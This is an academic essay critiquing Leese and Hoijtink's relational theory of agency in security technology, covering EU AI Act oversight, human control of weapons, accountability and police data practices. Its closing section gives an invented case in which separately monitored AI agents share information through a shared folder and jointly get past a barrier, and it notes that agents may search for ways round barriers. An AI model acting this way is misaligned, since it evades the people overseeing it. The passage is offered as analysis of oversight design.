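The demand that people make all decisions is hard to reconcile with Egbert and Leese's claim elsewhere in the book that decisions can often "not easily be attributed to either humans or systems". If they are right, a rule that only humans may decide is either impossible to follow or can be satisfied with a click. It makes more sense as a rule about authority, which requires that a particular person be able to stop an alert and answer for letting it through. A person can do both even when the software has influenced their judgement.

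The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles the four-eyes rule, but EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where the requirement is considered disproportionate.

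These duties under the Act were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for police uses. The duties cover certain tools that assess a person's risk of offending. The list of high-risk uses does not include forecasts of where burglaries will happen, and a program with fixed rules, like PRECOBS, may not count as AI under the Act. The safeguards that Egbert and Leese observed therefore depended mostly on police policy, and might continue to do so.

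### Meaningful human control of weapons

The AI Act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes. The debate over weapons centres on "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real and informed control over a system. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, the phrase first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, and there is still no agreement on how much control is enough.

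*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Roff and Moyes for delegates to international talks on such weapons, derives the demand for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that it is widely considered unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives the signal, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise is more demanding because it rules out many arrangements that have a human in the loop.

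Leese takes up this debate in "Configuring warfare", a chapter in Hoijtink and Leese's collection, where he applies Suchman's idea of configuration to weapons. According to the collection's introduction, which he wrote with Hoijtink, he argues that the idea of meaningful human control helps to draw the boundary between human and computer that it seems to presuppose.

If the rules for an air defence system require human approval for every shot, for example, engineers have to build in a pause, a screen that shows the target and a post for an operator. If the rules require only supervision, they build a veto button, and the crew learns to watch for errors. Until someone chooses between these rules, the system has no fixed human part to protect. The demand for control therefore helps shape the weapon, rather than restraining a finished machine from outside. *Hedging a Hybrid Space of Fact and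 Fiction*, the introduction to a 2025 book on autonomous weapons, similarly argues that ethical debates in general "co-create the realities" of the weapons they concern.

None of this makes the demand for human control pointless. Some boundaries between human and machine may be better than others even though people draw them, but Leese's argument alone gives no way of ranking them. That requires a standard, such as the one in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who campaign for limits on such weapons. The guidelines require a commander or operator to have full awareness of the target area when starting an attack, be able to react to changes since the planning stage, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means of aborting the attack quickly. The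 guidelines acknowledge comments from Lucy Suchman, from whom Leese takes the idea of configuration, so she evidently saw some use in setting such conditions.

Requirements for human control are hard to meet when machines act faster than people can think. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people could instead authorise a system's actions through an advance directive, a kind of contract that covers future situations. People would then exercise control before the system runs, as the departments that wrote their own software did with much of theirs. But ICRAC's guidelines call for someone who can respond when a target's status has changed since the planning stage, and an advance directive can do this only for changes its author foresaw. The disagreement is about whether responsibility requires judgement at the moment of the attack or whether careful judgement beforehand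 is enough.

### Who answers for harm?

In practice, the most serious objection to the account is that if people and machines produce an outcome together, nobody in particular may seem responsible when the outcome is a wrongful arrest or a dead civilian. Leese and Hoijtink raise this objection themselves. They admit that a notion of agency without intention or free will "fundamentally complicates the causal chain of reasoning" on which responsibility rests, and that traditional legal and ethical categories become increasingly difficult to apply, but they do not offer a solution.

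In both law and everyday morality, people can be responsible for things they did not bring about alone. The objection depends on denying this. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake, and two people who cause an accident together can both be blamed for it. Similarly, NERC could hold someone responsible for an untrimmed tree without believing that this person had caused the whole 2003 blackout.

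Shared agency is therefore compatible with responsibility, but it does not settle who is responsible. A database, an operator and a minister who ordered the software may all have affected the same arrest. Which of them should answer for it depends on who knew of the danger, who could have prevented it and who can give reasons. These criteria include much of what Wendt required of an agent and Leese and Hoijtink left out of their definition. They can still use their wide definition to explain outcomes, but they need a narrower one to assign blame.

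With those conditions added, the account is quite useful. Suppose police wrongly search someone in a risk area. An inquiry that looks only for the last person to approve the alert will blame the operator, whereas examining the whole arrangement may reveal a manager who discouraged rejections, a vendor who kept the criteria secret and a department that bought the product anyway. They may all blame one another, which is a good reason to settle in advance who is accountable for what.

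Other researchers also see agency as shared and are concerned with the human part in it. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode's research includes a project on the "distributed agency of humans and machines" in military AI as well as work on strengthening human agency in military decisions. These aims are compatible, since people can try to protect their share in a decision without supposing that they ever made it alone.

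Even when the rules clearly assign duties, an operator who assesses one machine-ranked target after another could come to consider only what the software measures, and the operator's approval would then add little. ICRAC's conditions of active participation and time to deliberate are meant to prevent this. Fieldwork with the police cannot show whether those conditions would succeed in war, because an operator who receives alerts once a day has time to telephone a colleague, while the crew of an air defence system may have only seconds.

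## Can the account explain power, and does it fit systems that act with less human input?

People and machines can produce an arrest together without having equal control over it. A minister can cancel the software and an operator can reject an alert, but the person under arrest can do neither. Critics of relational accounts worry that researchers will overlook such differences if they describe everyone and everything as contributing to the result.

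### Symmetry and power

The worry concerns a rule of method from STS. Actor-network theory, as Leese and Hoijtink summarise it, holds that every element of a network, whether an institution, a person or a thing, "should be seen as equally important". A researcher who follows this rule asks the same questions about a border database as about the official who uses it. The rule is a useful starting point because it stops the researcher from assuming that the most senior person mattered most, but it would be false as a finding. A traveller whom the database wrongly flags is also part of the network, yet has far less influence on it than the ministry that paid for the database.

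Claudia Aradau, a security scholar whose interview with the editors closes the 2019 collection, argues that a symmetric reading could and should still lead researchers to study how unequal relations of power, authority and knowledge come about. According to Leese and Hoijtink, this means asking who or what gets to speak and act, and what counts as evidence. Aradau also recommends drawing on feminist and post-colonial work.

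Symmetry is compatible with the study of power, but it is not enough to show who holds power. Under the 2019 definition, anything that has an effect has agency, so a researcher also has to ask who could have changed the arrangement and who is harmed when it goes wrong.

Mareile Kaufmann (2019), in *Who connects the dots?*, a chapter in the same collection, examined seven crime-prediction programs and interviewed 11 developers, programmers, police staff and other experts. Kaufmann had meant to study only the agency of algorithms. The editors write that larger social and political trajectories then became the focus. Kaufmann describes the change slightly differently, writing that "the net of relations around the algorithms almost forced itself into my analysis" and that human agency could not be left out. The net included the history of technology in police work, so the two descriptions overlap.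 But Kaufmann concludes that people and algorithms shape predictions jointly, which supports the relational account more than the objection to it.

The interviews contain a good deal about power that this conclusion does not explain. One officer estimated that about 20 per cent of police staff entered 80 per cent of the information in the database, so a minority of officers largely determined what an algorithm could learn from. Another interviewee expected those who set up algorithms to "become powerful people". A developer said that cleaning up the data and the algorithm would reduce predictive accuracy somewhat, and left policymakers to decide whether that was worthwhile. Another developer admitted that a department which sent large numbers of patrols to every marked hot spot would be policing poor minority communities, which was not what the software was for. All these people and programs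 shaped the result together, but the residents of those communities would bear the consequences, and Kaufmann interviewed only people who make, use or study such software.

Reviewers of the collection differed on how well it dealt with politics. A review on the website Intimacies of Remote Warfare welcomed its attention to the politics that go into a technology, and raised no objection about power. The reviewer for E-International Relations thought most chapters treated the decisions behind technologies in a "shallow way" and ignored organisational procedures, key individuals and disputes between interest groups. This criticism is harsh on Glouftsios, who followed the Visa Information System through years of negotiation. It also concerns how the contributors did their research rather than the relational account itself, which allows for the study of interest groups. The best reply would be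 a study of those groups, and Leese's later work on police and border data comes closest.

### A failed reform in a Swiss police department

In *Adding Government to Proof* (2025), Leese describes a dispute over how police officers should write reports. He spent a week inside a Swiss cantonal police department, where he had his own desk and keycard. Between March 2023 and May 2024, he conducted 19 interviews with police, the public prosecutor's office and the statistics office.

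Officers in the department wrote each report about a single case, for readers such as prosecutors, judges and insurers. The leadership expected the department's crime analysts to find patterns across many cases, which required uniform data. The report template had fixed fields for names, places and times, but officers used their own words to describe what had happened and why they had stopped someone. Leese describes the conflict between these two uses of the reports in terms he takes from Alain Desrosières, who wrote about the politics of statistics. Data serve as "proof" when they support a claim, and as "government" when an organisation uses them to plan and steer.

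The analysts designed a new screen with checkboxes for common kinds of violence, traffic incidents and property crime, as well as for hate crime and cybercrime, which were politically prominent at the time. The department mostly dropped the idea and settled for new guidelines and training, partly because patrol officers might tick the boxes carelessly or refuse to use them. A data manager who had trained as a police officer recalled that the main thing had always been "that the handcuffs clicked". Patrol officers also wanted to explain themselves freely so that their reports would "hold in court". Even some analysts turned against the checkboxes, and one said that such a screen recorded only "which officer ticked which box at which moment in time".

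So the analysts left the reports as they were and extracted what they needed from them. When somebody asked about suicides by jumping, for which the reports had no category, an analyst searched for words such as "bridge", "tower" and "height". The analyst also had to know which places in the city people tended to jump from, because a patrol that goes to a bridge and finds nobody there may record only a street address. For a study of sexualised violence, the analysts searched the officers' free text, and about a quarter of their data came from reports in which nobody had ticked the existing box.

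The case shows quite clearly that patrol officers gained within the department. They kept their freedom to decide what to write, although they rank below the leadership that wanted better analysis. They didn't even have to protest, because the expectation that they would fill in the boxes badly was enough. An organisation chart would not have revealed this power. The leadership still got its answers, but the analysts had to do the manual work afresh for each request.

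We learn much less from the case about the people in the reports. An officer made up a sample report for Leese about somebody the police had checked because of how they looked and acted. It has fields for the person's native language, any cash or valuables, and whether the officer searched their clothes. But Leese interviewed nobody who had been checked in this way. Free text might help these people, because an officer who has to give a reason gives a lawyer something to challenge, but it might equally help the officer justify a bad stop afterwards. The obvious way to find out would have been to interview defence lawyers and people the police had stopped.

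Leese adds that some errors in the extracted data are tolerable, because the data stay in the analysts' office and never have to serve as evidence. This is less reassuring for the public, since he also writes that such data inform crime prevention and the distribution of resources. When a count leads to more patrols on their street, residents have no equivalent of a defendant's chance to dispute a report in court.

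### Trust in European databases

The consequences for outsiders can be more serious in the Schengen Information System, through which European authorities share alerts about people and about objects such as stolen cars. According to eu-LISA's *2025 SIS statistics factsheet*, the system held 94.5 million alerts in 2025, and authorities searched it 17.5 billion times. Only a small share of the alerts concern people, but those alerts can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. An officer who finds a match often has to rely on a record created by a stranger in another country.

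Leese asks how officials come to trust such records. His answer, according to a talk announcement from CIPS (2025), a research centre at the University of Ottawa, is "data curation", the work of national and EU experts who look after the data. One case officer told Leese that trustworthiness was the most important quality of data. *Epistemic fusion* (2022), which Leese wrote with Georgios Glouftsios, covers another set of back offices, the Passenger Information Units that process air travellers' data.

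These experts are a good subject for research on power because they affect what border officers believe about the person in front of them, and few outsiders know they exist. However, an alert can be accurate, up to date and trusted by every official who reads it, and still be unjust. Better data would make a refusal of entry more reliable, but it would not make the rule behind it fairer. Statewatch's *EU states failing to uphold immigration data safeguards* cites the academic Jonas Bornemann, who argues that the system has shifted from criminal law towards migration at the cost of fundamental rights safeguards.

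Leese's research project has produced work on both problems. *Data quality in European law enforcement and border control cooperation*, a report on its survey research, calls for more professional work on data quality and for further harmonisation, which would mainly help administrators. *Between control and empowerment* (2024), a working paper, comes closer to the objection because it considers how reliable data affect migrants as well as state power, and treats data quality as a tool for both empowerment and control. For example, a correct record could help someone prove their identity, but it could also help the authorities deport them. Which happens depends on the law and on who may use the record, so a full answer must consider both as well as the data.

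More recent articles continue this research. The University of Zurich lists one from 2026 on code tables, the standard lists of values that let different authorities exchange records. Whoever writes such a list determines which descriptions of a person an official can enter, so these lists are a natural place to look for power. In *The Shifting Sands of Digital Transformation*, Bellanova, Glouftsios and Leese (2026) propose a political sociology of "tinkering and contestation". The Swiss analysts' keyword searches involved a lot of tinkering. Contestation matters more for the objection about power, provided that it includes objections from people outside the agencies.

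### Working with the people under study

Researchers cannot observe back offices without the agencies' consent. Evans, Leese and Rychnovská (2020), in *Science, technology, security*, propose "critical collaboration", in which researchers go beyond observing security practitioners and work with them, trying to make them more reflective about what they do and more responsive to democratic values. Here Leese and his co-authors address power explicitly, writing that people often invoke security "to justify violence, oppression and the maintenance of power".

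The main danger they see is co-optation, in which an agency uses a researcher's involvement as a "fig leaf" to legitimise a programme that the researcher would reject. In their example from peace research, some scholars who contributed to international interventions had hoped to address the causes of violence, but found that their knowledge of a conflict may have helped to reinforce existing power structures. Researchers can also adopt their hosts' vocabulary and write about "border management" when they mean keeping people out. For such reasons Mark Neocleous, whom they cite, rejects all collaboration with security agencies.

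Evans and colleagues reply that no research is impartial or apolitical, and that researchers should therefore collaborate with caution, public involvement and democratic procedures. The premise is true but doesn't support the conclusion, because a researcher who depends on an agency's consent has more to lose by criticising it than one who works from court records.

Leese's Swiss study was ordinary fieldwork, but the department's legal team still insisted on anonymity as a condition of access, because news of poor data could damage the department's image or have political consequences. Leese states this openly, and without the agreement there might have been no study. The condition was reasonable for learning how analysts work, but it prevents the public from knowing which department has poor data. Researchers who collaborate more closely with an agency would do well to settle their right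 to publish at the outset, and to interview people the agency has stopped or searched as well as its staff.

### When nobody approves the next step

Some of the Swiss analysts hoped that language models would eventually read the reports for them. Another objection to Leese's account is that it underestimates how far machines can act by themselves, and this becomes important as software takes over more of the steps between a question and an action.

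In 2019, Leese and Hoijtink wrote that a closer look at how technologies act usually shows that they do not act autonomously. This claim describes the machines of the time, so new machines can make it false. They also argued that agency is relational, arising from interaction. That is a proposal for how to describe action, and it should be judged by how much it helps to explain.

The claim about machines has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, a person usually has to act between the output and the effect. A surveillance alert, for example, has no effect on the person in the picture until a guard acts on it. In the weaker version, people only have to be involved in some way, as the analysts who maintain counterterrorism software are. When Kaufmann asked whether people would drop out of making predictions, one interviewee answered that "someone needs to push that 'On'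 button". If pushing the button is enough, no machine will ever count as autonomous and the claim is empty, so only the stronger version is worth testing.

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long series of steps, are the obvious test case. Once someone gives an agent a task and the necessary access, it can write and run code, change files or send messages without anyone approving each step.

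The stronger version of the claim does not hold for agents like these. These agents do not refute the claim about what "usually" happens, because many police programs still wait for an operator, but whether that claim is true now depends heavily on which systems one counts. The same is true of claims in the reviews of the collection. The E-International Relations review described machines as doing "only what they are designed to do", and the one in Intimacies of Remote Warfare said that robots were more likely to assist people than to replace them.

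The relational claim applies much better to systems that act with less human input. An agent can affect other computers only if it has tools and a network connection, and somebody had to provide these, set the task and decide how closely to monitor the agent. The claim also covers agents that work together, since a group that shares its findings may do something that no member could do alone. Leese and Hoijtink's examples mostly join people with machines, but their definition does not require a person in every interaction.

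It is harder to say whether this explains anything new. A standard inquiry examines which mistakes people made and how the machines behaved. It would look at access, goals and monitoring anyway, so a theory that only directs attention to them adds little. The relational account is more helpful when every part works as intended.

In an invented case, one team lets its agents write to a shared folder to save their results. A second team scores the agents on whether they finish a task, and a third monitors each agent separately. The agents start leaving useful information for one another in the folder, and together they get past a barrier that had stopped each of them. No team has broken a rule, and no single agent's record looks alarming. An inquiry looking for a careless employee or a faulty program will find neither, but a description of how the folder, the scoring and the monitoring combined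 explains what happened.

Accident investigators have long looked for such combinations without needing a theory of non-human agency. The relational account is therefore better than a narrow search for errors, but not obviously better than good accident research. Leese's approach could add the history of the arrangement, including why the company wanted its agents to have that access, who objected, and whether anyone with authority listened. An inquiry that only has to prevent a repeat may never address these questions, which the objection about power also raises.

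The 2019 definition leaves out intention, though, and for agents of this kind that omission matters in practice. An AI agent that meets a barrier may search for a way round it, unlike a tree that hits a fence. Whoever designs the barrier needs to know what the agent is working towards and what it does when its first attempt fails. To explain such software, researchers would have to bring intention back, at least in the modest sense of a goal that stays the same while the means change.
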